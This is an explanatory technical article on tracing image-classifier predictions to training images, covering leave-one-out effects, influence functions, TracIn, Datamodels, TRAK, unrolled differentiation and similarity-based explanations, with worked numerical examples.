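# Tracing an image classifier's predictions to its training images: what makes such explanations useful to people

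## What tracing a prediction to training images means, and for whom

Training-data attribution explains a machine-learning model's behavior by identifying the training data that shaped it. For an image classifier, which assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, the method scores every training picture by its effect on a particular prediction. Feature attribution, the better-known kind of explanation, marks the parts of the input picture that mattered, usually as a heatmap.

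An example from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows what people hope to get from tracing a prediction to training images. The researchers adapted a neural network to a collection of animal photographs until it classified more than 90% of test images correctly. The network labelled one test image of an antelope as a deer, and the developer wants to know which training images led to this mistake. The antelope photograph is the query image, the one whose prediction needs explaining.

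The network made this mistake repeatedly. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, and labeled 12 of those 15 as deer. For all 12, the scoring method of Yeh and colleagues ranked the same four training images among those counting most strongly against "antelope". All four show antelopes, but each is labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues think the network had learned to give "antelope" a low score when small antelopes stand beside something bigger, and they suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per image. They may well be right, but they do not report retraining the network without the four images, so their experiment does not show whether the errors would go away. The four images could also explain at most why "antelope" scored low, not why "deer" scored highest.

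### Removing one image and retraining

A neural network contains many adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. The most common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability on the right label. It is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter, and training takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's last layer computes a score for each label from a list of numbers that represents the image. This list is called the embedding, and images that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together.

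With these terms the developer's question has an exact form. Train the network on everything, and write θ for the resulting parameters. Train it again without training image i, and write θ₋ᵢ for the result. For a query image x and a label y, the leave-one-out effect of image i is

leave-one-out effect of i = L(x, y; θ₋ᵢ) − L(x, y; θ)

where L is the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, give the same formula with the same sign. If the loss goes up once the image is gone, the effect is positive and the image was supporting the label y. If the loss goes down, the effect is negative and the image was opposing it. The literature also calls supporting images proponents or excitatory examples, and opposing images opponents or inhibitory examples.

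As Hammoudeh and Lowd note, the label y does not have to be the true one, and the choice can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full network gives the antelope image a probability of 0.70 for "deer" and 0.25 for "antelope". Without a certain training image, these become 0.60 and 0.36. Computed for the predicted label, "deer", the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.51, an effect of about +0.15. Computed for the true label, "antelope", the loss falls from 1.39 to 1.02, an effect of about −0.36. So the same training image supports the prediction and opposes the correct answer. The two effects are the same when the network is right but can differ when it is wrong, which is when people usually want an explanation. Unless stated otherwise, a supporting image is one that supports the label the network gave, and an attribution score refers to that same label, with positive values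 for support and negative values for opposition.

Some papers define the score differently. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) uses the same subtraction but fixes y as the true answer, so its score measures a change in correctness. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reverses the sign, so supporting images get negative scores. Comparing scores from two papers therefore requires checking which answer y stands for and which sign means support.

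Scoring a training set of n images under this definition takes n + 1 rounds of training. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), so scoring it would take an impractical 1,281,168 rounds. The scores would also be noisy. Two rounds of training on identical data produce somewhat different networks because the starting values and the order of the images are random, and removing a single image can easily make less difference than this noise. Averaging over more networks helps, but halving the error on one image's effect takes about four times as many networks, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd. Researchers are therefore interested in influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained network.

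Leave-one-out effects also have a limit that more computing can't remove. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same deer. Removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both score close to zero, but removing both might flip the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related images generally have a larger effect as a group than the sum of their separate effects. From a leave-one-out effect near zero, a developer can therefore conclude that removing that one image while keeping all the others would barely change the prediction, but not that images of its kind are unimportant.

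### Resembling the query image and changing its prediction

In practice, people see the query image beside a row of training images. The row may show the training images that resemble the query image or the ones that changed the prediction, and a viewer can't tell which from the pictures alone. The field's vocabulary doesn't make the distinction clear either. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the software toolkit quanda, uses that term both for methods that estimate the effect of removing training images and retraining the model, and for methods that look up the training images the model treats as similar. It is better to call the second group similarity-based explanations and to keep "attribution" for claims about effects.

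The training images that support a prediction often look like the query because a training step that lowers the loss on one image tends to lower it on others with similar embeddings and the same label. The method behind the antelope example uses embedding similarity directly. It scores a training image by multiplying the similarity between its embedding and the query's by a weight for how strongly the training image still affects the last layer, so both must be large for the image to count.

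A training image's resemblance to the test image does not show whether it supported the prediction or opposed it. In an experiment in *Integrated Influence*, the eight training images most opposed to labelling a handwritten 4 as "4" are all 9s that look like a 4. A gallery ranked by resemblance could put these 9s near the front, and a viewer who took the gallery for a list of causes would believe they had led the network to predict 4, when they had worked against that prediction.

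Most direct comparisons of visual similarity and influence come from image generators, which produce pictures instead of labels, so they apply only loosely to classifiers. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) found that ready-made measures of visual similarity do well above chance at identifying the training images behind a generated one, but it warns against equating similarity with influence. *GUDA* (2026) scored groups of training images by their average similarity to the output, which was sometimes competitive at ordering the groups but usually weaker at identifying the most important one. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), the training data identified by a form of counterfactual removal resembled the generated image when the training set was small, but less so as it grew. If classifiers behave the same way, similarity is a better stand-in for influence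 in small demonstrations than in the large systems where people would want to use it.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. They wrote about models that process text, but the distinction applies to image classifiers with little change. For attribution, an explanation is faithful if it is correct about what happens when the training data change, which can in principle be checked. A third property is usefulness. An explanation is useful if it makes somebody better at a stated task, such as catching wrong predictions.

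An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Three invented cases, all for the antelope that the network called a deer:

- *Plausible only.* A separate program, which has no connection to the network, finds three fine photographs of deer in similar grass. The viewer nods. Removing the three would leave the prediction as it was, and since the program finds equally good matches for right and wrong predictions, the viewer catches no more errors than before.
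- *Faithful only.* Somebody does the retraining, many times over, and establishes that the largest effect comes from a blurry but correctly labelled photograph of a moose. That is true, but to the viewer it looks like a glitch, and it gives the developer nothing to repair.
- *Useful only.* The program picks training images at random, and displays three when the network is confident and one when it is not. Nobody would take them for reasons, and they had no particular effect on the prediction. But a user who notices the pattern starts to distrust the single pictures, and catches more mistakes.

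The last case adapts an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a made-up system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users do better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and there will always be some counterexample.

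The four mislabelled images from the beginning are therefore highly plausible as an explanation. Checking whether they are also faithful would require the results of a retraining, which Yeh and colleagues do not report. Their usefulness depends on who is looking at them.

### Three users and their decisions

The developer has to decide whether to drop an image, correct its label, collect more pictures of antelopes, or leave the data alone and change something else. An unfaithful attribution rarely does more than waste the developer's time, because the developer can make the change, retrain, and see whether the error is still there. An attribution that is only roughly right can still be useful if it narrows a search from thousands of images to a few dozen.

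The person who receives a prediction, such as a doctor with a label for a scan, has to decide whether to accept it, can't retrain the model, and usually gets only one look. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and found that those who used a system without building it mainly struggled to know how far to trust it, and generally had little interest in its training data. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own network, but users and builders are clearly in different positions even without this evidence. Plausible explanations do the most harm to people who only receive predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

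An outside auditor has to decide whether a system someone else trained is fit for use or breaks a rule. The auditor may have neither the training images nor the means to retrain the model, and the company that supplies them has a stake in the outcome. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists auditing among the established uses of attribution, but notes that the literature rarely considers participants who manipulate the scores while keeping the model accurate. An auditor needs attributions that remain faithful even when someone has an interest in distorting them.

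### From outliers to influential neighbours

The idea of deleting a data point to see its effect is older than image classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s, including Cook and Weisberg, who wanted to find the outliers that distort a regression line. In ordinary least squares, a single outlier can shift the line arbitrarily far. Cook and Weisberg called the technique case deletion diagnostics.

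Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, used influence to help people understand a classifier's mistakes. In their example, a system labels a ceiling fan a chair, which makes sense once one sees that the influential training images are chairs with fan-shaped bases. They trained one classifier with an image labelled positive and another with it labelled negative, instead of leaving it out, and defined its influence as the difference between their predictions for the query. This is also too slow to do for every image, so they built a fast approximation for boosting, a technique that combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. After 22 seconds of preparation on 11,407 examples, it could compare one example with 1,000 others in 2 seconds, fast enough for a person to browse.

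The user's next step depends on the result of the trace. If the influential neighbours have wrong or inconsistent labels, the user fixes the labels. If no training image has much influence, the training set probably needs more examples of this kind. If many neighbours from both classes are influential and all are correctly labelled, the features that describe the images are probably too poor to tell the classes apart.

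Kabra and colleagues tested their measure of nearness by retraining, using twelve sets of video frames of fruit fly behaviour. For each wrong prediction, they flipped the labels of the 25 nearest training examples with the opposite label and trained again. For the behaviour "touch", the mispredicted frame's score improved by a median of 0.62, where 1 stands for a confident prediction. The improvement was 0.55 when they chose the examples by plain distance between features, and 0.17 when they chose at random. Their measure beat plain distance on all twelve behaviours, though plain distance evidently gave much of the same improvement.

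They also used the tool to clean up a set of 2,854 examples of flies turning, removing 95 labels and adding 125. They measured the error rate only on frames where the old and new classifiers disagreed, and there it fell from 80% to 20%. Exactly one of the two is right on each of these frames, so the new classifier was right on about four in five. They don't give its overall accuracy.

Kabra and colleagues trained boosted classifiers on 28 categories of insects from ImageNet, using embeddings from a deep network as features. They compared a selection of misclassified images with their four nearest neighbours, found using the fast approximation, this time without retraining, and saw that the pictures had similar backgrounds. The result was almost an aside, though later work on shortcuts took it further. Kabra and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal and add that background is often sensible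 to rely on, since many insects live only in particular habitats. To find out whether the backgrounds caused the mistakes, someone would have to change the background and leave the insect as it is.

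## Estimating the effect of removing a training image

Kabra and colleagues built their fast approximation for boosting. Deep networks need other estimates, because measuring effects by retraining takes a lot of computation even on a small scale. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked their estimates against real retraining results. They used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters over the picture), and 3,072 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They drew 100 random halves of these images and trained 50 networks on each, 5,000 in total. Removing the images one at a time with the same number of repeats would have taken 153,650 networks, and even that would probably have been too few because of the noise between training runs.

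The methods below avoid most of this retraining. Some need only one trained network but make strong assumptions about how training works, while others need more networks but assume less.

### Influence functions

Each training image has a weight in the training loss, normally 1, and removing the image means setting its weight to 0. An influence function measures how fast the trained parameters change as that weight starts to drop from 1. We can estimate the effect of removing the image by assuming that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches 0. Statisticians had used influence functions on small models for decades before *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

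At the end of training the network is, ideally, at a minimum of the average training loss, where the gradients of all n training images cancel out. Reducing the weight of image i leaves a small imbalance, proportional to the gradient gᵢ of the loss on that image. The parameters then shift until the gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the average training loss. The Hessian, H, describes this curvature: it is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. Where the loss curves steeply, a small shift restores the balance, and where it is nearly flat, the parameters have to move a long way. The shift is roughly H⁻¹gᵢ/n, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying it by gₓ, the gradient of the loss on the query image, gives the change in the query's loss:

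estimated effect of i = (1/n) gₓᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The inputs are one trained network, its training set, and a query image with a label. The output is one number for each training image, in the same units and with the same sign as the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an image instead of removing it.

Koh and Liang showed that both the training gradient and the Hessian matter, using a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to support the label "7" for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to oppose it, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some extent. The full formula showed that many 7s in fact opposed the label, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. Leaving out the factor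 for the training loss gave large scores to many images that the model already fitted well, even though removing them would change very little.

### An example with three labels

The error in the estimate is easy to see in a model with a single parameter, which predicts the same number for every input. The training labels are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is half the squared error, so training sets that number to their mean, 5. The test label is 3, so the test loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2.

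Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 3 and the test loss to 0, so the leave-one-out effect is −2. For the influence function, the gradient of the test loss is 5 − 3 = 2, the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. This gives an estimate of (1/3) × 2 × (−4) = −2.67. The estimate has the right sign, but its magnitude is a third too large.

| Label removed | New prediction | True effect | Estimated effect |
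|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +4.13 | +2.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +1.13 | +0.67 |
| 9 | 3.0 | −2.00 | −2.67 |

The error for the 9 comes from two mistakes that partly cancel. The first is that the formula underestimates how far the prediction moves, giving a shift of −4/3 ≈ −1.33 instead of −2, because the Hessian still includes the curvature that the 9 contributed. The formula therefore divides the imbalance of 4 by three labels, when only two remain after the 9 is removed and the correct distance is 4/2.

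The second mistake concerns the test loss. The formula approximates the loss as a straight line with slope 2, but the loss flattens out as the prediction approaches 3. With the true shift of −2, the straight line would give an effect of −4, twice the true value. With the underestimated shift of −1.33, the true curve would give −1.78, which is too small in magnitude. The influence function combines the underestimated shift with the straight line, which gives −2.67.

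In this model both mistakes shrink as the training set grows, because one label among 50,000 contributes almost none of the curvature. In a neural network, however, an unusual image can be nearly the only one that constrains the parameters in some direction, and its share of the curvature there stays large however many other images there are. The estimate is therefore likely to be worst for the outliers that people most want to find. But the table shows that even poor estimates can put the training examples in the right order, which is enough for choosing which images to show.

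### Computing with the inverse Hessian

The Hessian is too large to store for most networks. Koh and Liang's classifier for the ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters would have 100 trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

However, the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient, and this can be built up gradually. For a number a between 0 and 1,

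1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

and the same series works for a suitably scaled matrix. Each new term requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which costs about as much as computing a gradient and never requires the whole matrix. Koh and Liang used random samples of training images for these products, so that a single step did not need the whole training set. After finding the product for a query, they multiplied it by the gradient of each training image in turn. A full search therefore costs one series of steps plus a pass through the training set for every query.

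The series converges slowly when the curvature, a, is small. If a is 0.5, seven terms give 99% of the answer. If a is 0.01, 100 terms give only 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 460. Trained networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so the series can need thousands of terms. Stopping early leaves those directions largely out of the estimate.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula for the shift meaningless. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This makes the answer well defined again, but it treats nearly flat directions as more curved than they are.

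In Koh and Liang's first tests, the estimates for the digit classifier, which is convex, closely matched the results of retraining. They then tested a convolutional network that was still improving after 500,000 steps. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated effects, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, and Koh and Liang started each retraining from the existing parameters. The effects of such retraining are easier to estimate than those of training from scratch, which can produce a quite different network. Researchers have since disagreed about how well the result holds for larger networks.

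Sharp corners in the loss also make the estimates less accurate. Koh and Liang tested a classifier whose loss is two straight lines joined at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both sides, so the formula can't account for how close an image is to the corner, and it greatly overestimated the effects of removing images. When they rounded off the corner for the calculation, the correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by retraining rose to 0.95.

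They also used influence to change predictions. They took a large pretrained network and trained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. For a chosen test image, they calculated how to alter the pixels of a training image to raise the loss on the test image, retrained, and repeated this up to 100 times. The alterations were too small to see. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 test images, and altering ten flipped all but one. This is good evidence that influence scores identify real causes of a prediction, at least when only the last layer is trained. But the influential images do not always look relevant, and some of the training images that most supported the label "fish" for a picture of a clownfish were of dogs.

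### Following the training run with TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following the training run. Their method, TracIn, starts from the case where each training step uses one image. Each step slightly changes the loss on the query, and TracIn credits the image with any decrease. An image's score is the sum of its credits over the whole run, and the scores of all the images add up exactly to the total decrease in the query's loss.

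In practice this bookkeeping would require knowing the query before training begins. It also fails when a step uses a batch of images, because there is no obvious way to divide the change among them. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the one-image assumption unrealistic, since training that way would be far too slow. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate. For a small step of size η, the decrease in the query's loss is about η times the product of the two gradients, and such products can be divided among the images in a batch. Instead of replaying every step, they use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers commonly save during training:

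TracIn score of i = Σ over checkpoints c of η_c × gᵢ(θ_c) · gₓ(θ_c)

The inputs are the checkpoints, the step sizes, the training set and the query. Positive scores mean support, as with the leave-one-out effect. Because the products involve no Hessian, one can compute compressed training gradients in advance and find the highest scores with fast nearest-neighbour software.

In a test on handwritten digits, the gradient products predicted the change in loss at individual steps with a correlation of 0.978. Using only a few checkpoints introduces more error. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full record than the last one did, because gradients become tiny once the network fits its data. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also warns that using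 only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

TracIn also measures something different from the effect of removal. Suppose that, in the three-label example, the model predicted 1 at the first of two saved checkpoints and 5 at the second. At the first, the gradient products for the labels 2, 4 and 9 are 2, 6 and 16, all positive because each label was pulling the prediction up towards the test label, 3. At the second, they are 6, 2 and −8. With equal step sizes, each label has a total of 8, so TracIn ranks all three as equally supportive, although removing the 9 would lower the test loss and removing either of the others would raise it. The total is a reasonable account of training, since the 9 did help at first, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to delete the 9. The last checkpoint alone would have given the right signs here, although Garima and colleagues advise against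 relying on that kind of checkpoint.

The difference can be an advantage for TracIn. Two nearly identical photographs of a deer can both have leave-one-out effects near zero, but TracIn gives each of them credit for the training steps that used it. Garima and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer their definition. It is a stronger reason for someone who wants to know where the network learned something than for someone who wants to predict the effect of a deletion. The formula also gives a score to an image that was never in the training set. That score estimates what the image would have done at those checkpoints, although it had no effect on the actual network.

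Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to a ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They used three checkpoints and only the last layer, and compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers. Using only the last layer makes the calculation practical but misses any influence an image had on earlier layers, where the network learns which visual features to detect. They also removed misclassified training images from the results, because these have large gradients and so rank near the top for many unrelated queries. Later variants rescale the gradients to reduce this problem.

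### Datamodels

It is also possible to ignore gradients and treat training as a black box. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Datamodels*. They train many networks, each on a random subset of the training images, and record every network's output for the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of images that were in the subset:

predicted output for subset S = b + sum of wᵢ over the images i in S

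The weight wᵢ is the score of image i. A positive weight means that the image supports the label if the output measures confidence in that label, and opposes the label if the output is a loss.

Training on each pair of the three labels gives test losses of 0 for {2, 4}, 3.125 for {2, 9} and 6.125 for {4, 9}. Without the constant b, the weights −1.5 for the 2, 1.5 for the 4 and 4.625 for the 9 reproduce all three losses exactly. The 9 has the largest weight, so including it raises the loss most. But for the full set, the same weights predict a loss of 4.625, while the true loss is 2. The weights fit subsets of the size used to estimate them and can be badly wrong for other sizes. So a datamodel fitted on random halves of the data is a poor guide to the exact size of the effect of deleting one image from the full set.

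Datamodels assume that the effects of different images add up, but they need no assumptions about convexity or convergence. Wang and colleagues credit *Datamodels* with discovering that additivity is approximately true of real networks. It cannot be exactly true, because if either of the two deer photographs is enough to secure the label, the second adds nothing to the first. Even so, random halves handle this case better than leave-one-out does. Each photograph is missing from half of the subsets, and the other makes a visible difference there, so each gets about half the credit.

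The main drawback is that the regression requires training many networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the regression has 50,001 unknowns, and solving it in the ordinary way would take at least that many networks. A penalty that pushes most weights to zero reduces the number needed if only a few images matter for any one query, but with too few networks the weights still mostly reflect noise. The same networks can be reused for each new query, which needs only one prediction from each network and a new regression.

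### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) developed TRAK to get similar information from far fewer networks. TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation. A small change to the final parameters changes the network's output by roughly the gradient of the output times that change. If this held for larger changes too, the network would amount to a linear classifier that describes each image by its gradient. Statisticians already have good formulas for estimating how leaving out one training example affects such a classifier.

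The gradients are still as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that compresses each one to k numbers. Random compression roughly preserves the products between long vectors, and these products are what the formula needs. Write φᵢ for the compressed gradient of training image i, φₓ for that of the query, and Φ for the table that contains the compressed gradients of all training images. For one network, the score is

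score of i = φₓᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the training image's own label. TRAK then averages over several networks, usually trained on different random subsets, to reduce the noise from any single training run.

Like an influence function, the formula combines a gradient, an inverse matrix and another gradient, but its matrix is much smaller. With k = 512, the matrix has about 262,000 entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it immediately. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little influence to training images that the network already classifies with confidence. The score estimates a change in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the query's label, so its units differ from those of an influence function for the loss.

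More detail in the compressed gradients does not always help. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of k between 128 and 20,480 when they ran TRAK on their 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and 512 worked best. One likely reason is that a matrix built from 3,072 images has no inverse once k exceeds 3,072. The linear approximation is a more serious limitation because, if removing some images would have led the network to learn different visual features, the gradients at the old parameters contain little information about that change.

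### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions use the finished network and do not account for the training run that produced it. Unrolled differentiation methods calculate how a small change in an image's weight would have spread through that run. Changing the weight slightly changes the parameter update at every step that uses the image. In a direction with curvature a, each later step multiplies what remains of that change by about 1 − ηa, where η is the step size. If ηa is 0.01, about 37% of the change remains after 100 steps. The estimated shift in the final parameters is the sum of what remains of all these changes. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the query gives the attribution score, as before.

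If the curvature stays constant and training continues for long enough, unrolled differentiation gives the same result as an influence function, because the remaining nudges add up to the series that Koh and Liang used for the inverse Hessian. The two methods give different results when developers stop training early or train in several stages on different data.

An exact calculation has to follow the entire training run. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation with a method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments, typically three, and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. Each segment then needs a calculation much like one influence function, using checkpoints from that segment and the step sizes. SOURCE can fail when the network changes quickly within a segment, because an average over the segment then doesn't describe any moment of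 training very well.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this averaging by fixing all the random choices in the training run. The query's final loss then depends only on the weights of the training images, and working backwards through the run once gives the exact rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Ilyas and Engstrom call the result near-optimal attribution in their title. However, each query requires going back through the whole run, and developers have to control training closely enough to reproduce it. The score also applies only to that run, so someone who wants to know what would usually happen without the image has to average scores over several runs.

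Unrolled differentiation doesn't assume convexity or convergence, but it still extends a rate of change in a straight line from a weight of 1 to 0. In the example with three labels, unrolling a run that continues until the model predicts 5 gives −2.67 again, so the error remains even though the derivative is exact. The methods' computing requirements and the meanings of their scores compare as follows.

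| Method | Networks needed | Work for each new query | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One | A product with the inverse Hessian, then the gradients of all training images | Effect of a small weight change on a finished network |
| TracIn | One, with several checkpoints | A gradient at each checkpoint, then a search of stored gradients | Credit for lowering the query's loss during training |
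| Datamodels | Thousands or more | A prediction from each network and a regression | Average effect of including the image in a random subset |
| TRAK | Several | A compressed gradient for each network | Effect of removal in a linear approximation |
| SOURCE | One, with several checkpoints | An approximate inverse product for each segment | Effect of a small weight change during an averaged run |
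| MAGIC | One reproducible run | A pass back through the run | Effect of a small weight change during that exact run |

### Better curvature, better estimates

Influence functions have performed poorly in several public comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that they sometimes did worse than plain gradient products, which don't use the Hessian. Perhaps the theory doesn't apply to neural networks, or perhaps it does and researchers have computed the inverse Hessian too roughly. Two papers from 2025 tested the second explanation using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs for networks retrained on random subsets of the training data.

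Many researchers now replace the iterative series with EK-FAC, an approximation that ignores any interaction between the curvature of different layers. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients that flow back during training. These assumptions break a huge matrix into small pieces that are easy to invert. Convolutional layers require further assumptions about how gradients at different positions in the image are related. EK-FAC requires little computation, but additional computation cannot correct its errors.

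Wang and colleagues combined the shortcut with the series in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it at each step using the curvature on a random batch of training images. The shortcut also rescales the problem so that flat and steep directions converge at more similar speeds. In the image experiments, they ran ASTRA for 200 steps per query, while the plain series can take thousands. A full search takes only moderately more computation than with EK-FAC, because both methods have to go through the gradients of the whole training set.

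ASTRA improved the estimates in almost all of the seven settings tested, four of which used images. With one trained network, influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several networks often raised this to 0.6. The gain was especially large for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where influence functions scored 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging, compared with 0.25 with EK-FAC. Averaging contributed to the 0.6, so better curvature estimates may not explain the whole difference. ASTRA also improved SOURCE, which suggests that rough curvature estimates had limited the accuracy of both SOURCE and influence functions.

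The improvement seems to come largely from the nearly flat directions. Wang and colleagues restricted the estimate to high-curvature directions for two small networks, one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, and the LDS fell substantially. As the series continued, the high-curvature directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged. Wang and colleagues also showed that stopping the plain series after J steps of size α is roughly the same as adding damping of 1/(αJ). On CIFAR-10 the best step size for the plain series was 0.01, so stopping after 200 steps adds damping of 0.5, about 36 times the 0.014 they had chosen. Stopping there would have unintentionally removed much of the useful information.

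Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, worked on a smaller scale, where they could compute the Hessian itself. They trained simple fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and simplified the Hessian in stages. The first simplification drops the curvature that comes from the network's nonlinearity and gives the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second ignores interactions between layers, the third gives EK-FAC, and the last gives K-FAC, an older and cruder version of the same approximation. They retrained about 5,000 times to evaluate each setting.

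The LDS generally fell as the approximation became cruder, although the Gauss–Newton matrix was often about as good as the full Hessian. The size of an error in the curvature poorly predicted how much it lowered the LDS. In an eight-layer network trained for ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused under 4% of the total curvature error but about 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5% of the loss in LDS, and ignoring the interactions between layers caused the most, at 47%. The methods also performed more alike after long training, so a more accurate approximation improved the LDS less.

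These findings show a limit to what ASTRA can achieve, because its steps converge towards the damped Gauss–Newton answer rather than the full-Hessian one. The difference probably matters little for a well-trained network, but it could matter a lot for one whose training stopped early, where a method that follows the training run is likely to be the better choice.

The two papers are evidence against the view that influence functions fail on neural networks in principle, since the same formula does much better with improved numerical methods. Still, estimates with an LDS of 0.6 are far from reliable predictions of what retraining would do. That score also comes from small experiments, because checking an estimate requires thousands of retrainings. Wang and colleagues used at most 6,144 training images in their image experiments, and Hong and colleagues did not test convolutional networks.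 For a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, the amount of computation needed for these scores is fairly predictable, but any estimate of their accuracy is mostly an extrapolation from training sets at least 200 times smaller.

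## Finding training images the model treats as similar

Looking up the training images most similar to the query image is quicker than estimating each training image's influence. The developer has to choose which list of numbers represents each image and how to compare two lists. Both choices affect which images rank as most similar, and the choice of list also determines how much the result depends on the model, if at all.

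### Pixels, embeddings and gradients

The simplest way to find similar training images is to compare pixel values. The nearest neighbours are the training images whose pixels differ least from the query's. This search doesn't use the model, so a trained network and an untrained one get the same neighbours. Pixel similarity is also a poor guide to what a picture shows. Shifting a photograph of a deer slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values, while a photograph of a horse on a similar lawn may match many of them. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared fourteen measures of similarity and included pixel distances only as a naive baseline.

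An embedding search uses all the network's layers before the last one, so two deer in different poses are neighbours if those layers respond to them alike. But the search ignores the last layer and the training labels, so an antelope labelled "zebra" appears among the neighbours if its embedding is close to the query's, whether it supported or opposed the prediction.

Gradients add information about an image's label, because they are computed from the loss, which depends on the label. Two images with similar gradients would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training.

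In the last layer the gradient has a simple form. Write down the probability the network gives to each label and subtract 1 from the entry for the image's own label. This is the image's error list, and the last-layer gradient contains every product of an entry in the error list and an entry in the embedding. The dot product of two such gradients, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, therefore splits into two factors:

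gradient product = (error list of x · error list of i) × (embedding of x · embedding of i)

Take the antelope that the network labelled a deer, with invented probabilities of 0.70 for "deer", 0.25 for "antelope" and 0.05 for "horse". For the predicted label, its error list is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05). Suppose three training images have equally similar embeddings:

| Training image | Error list (deer, antelope, horse) | Product with the query's error list |
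|---|---|---|
| Deer that the network partly confuses with an antelope | (−0.30, 0.28, 0.02) | 0.16 |
| Deer that the network partly confuses with a horse | (−0.30, 0.02, 0.28) | 0.11 |
| Antelope that the network mostly takes for a deer | (0.60, −0.70, 0.10) | −0.35 |

An embedding search would rank all three training images equally. The gradient product gives the antelope a negative score, because fitting that image better would make "deer" less likely for the query. It also gives a higher score to the deer on which the network makes errors similar to those it makes on the query.

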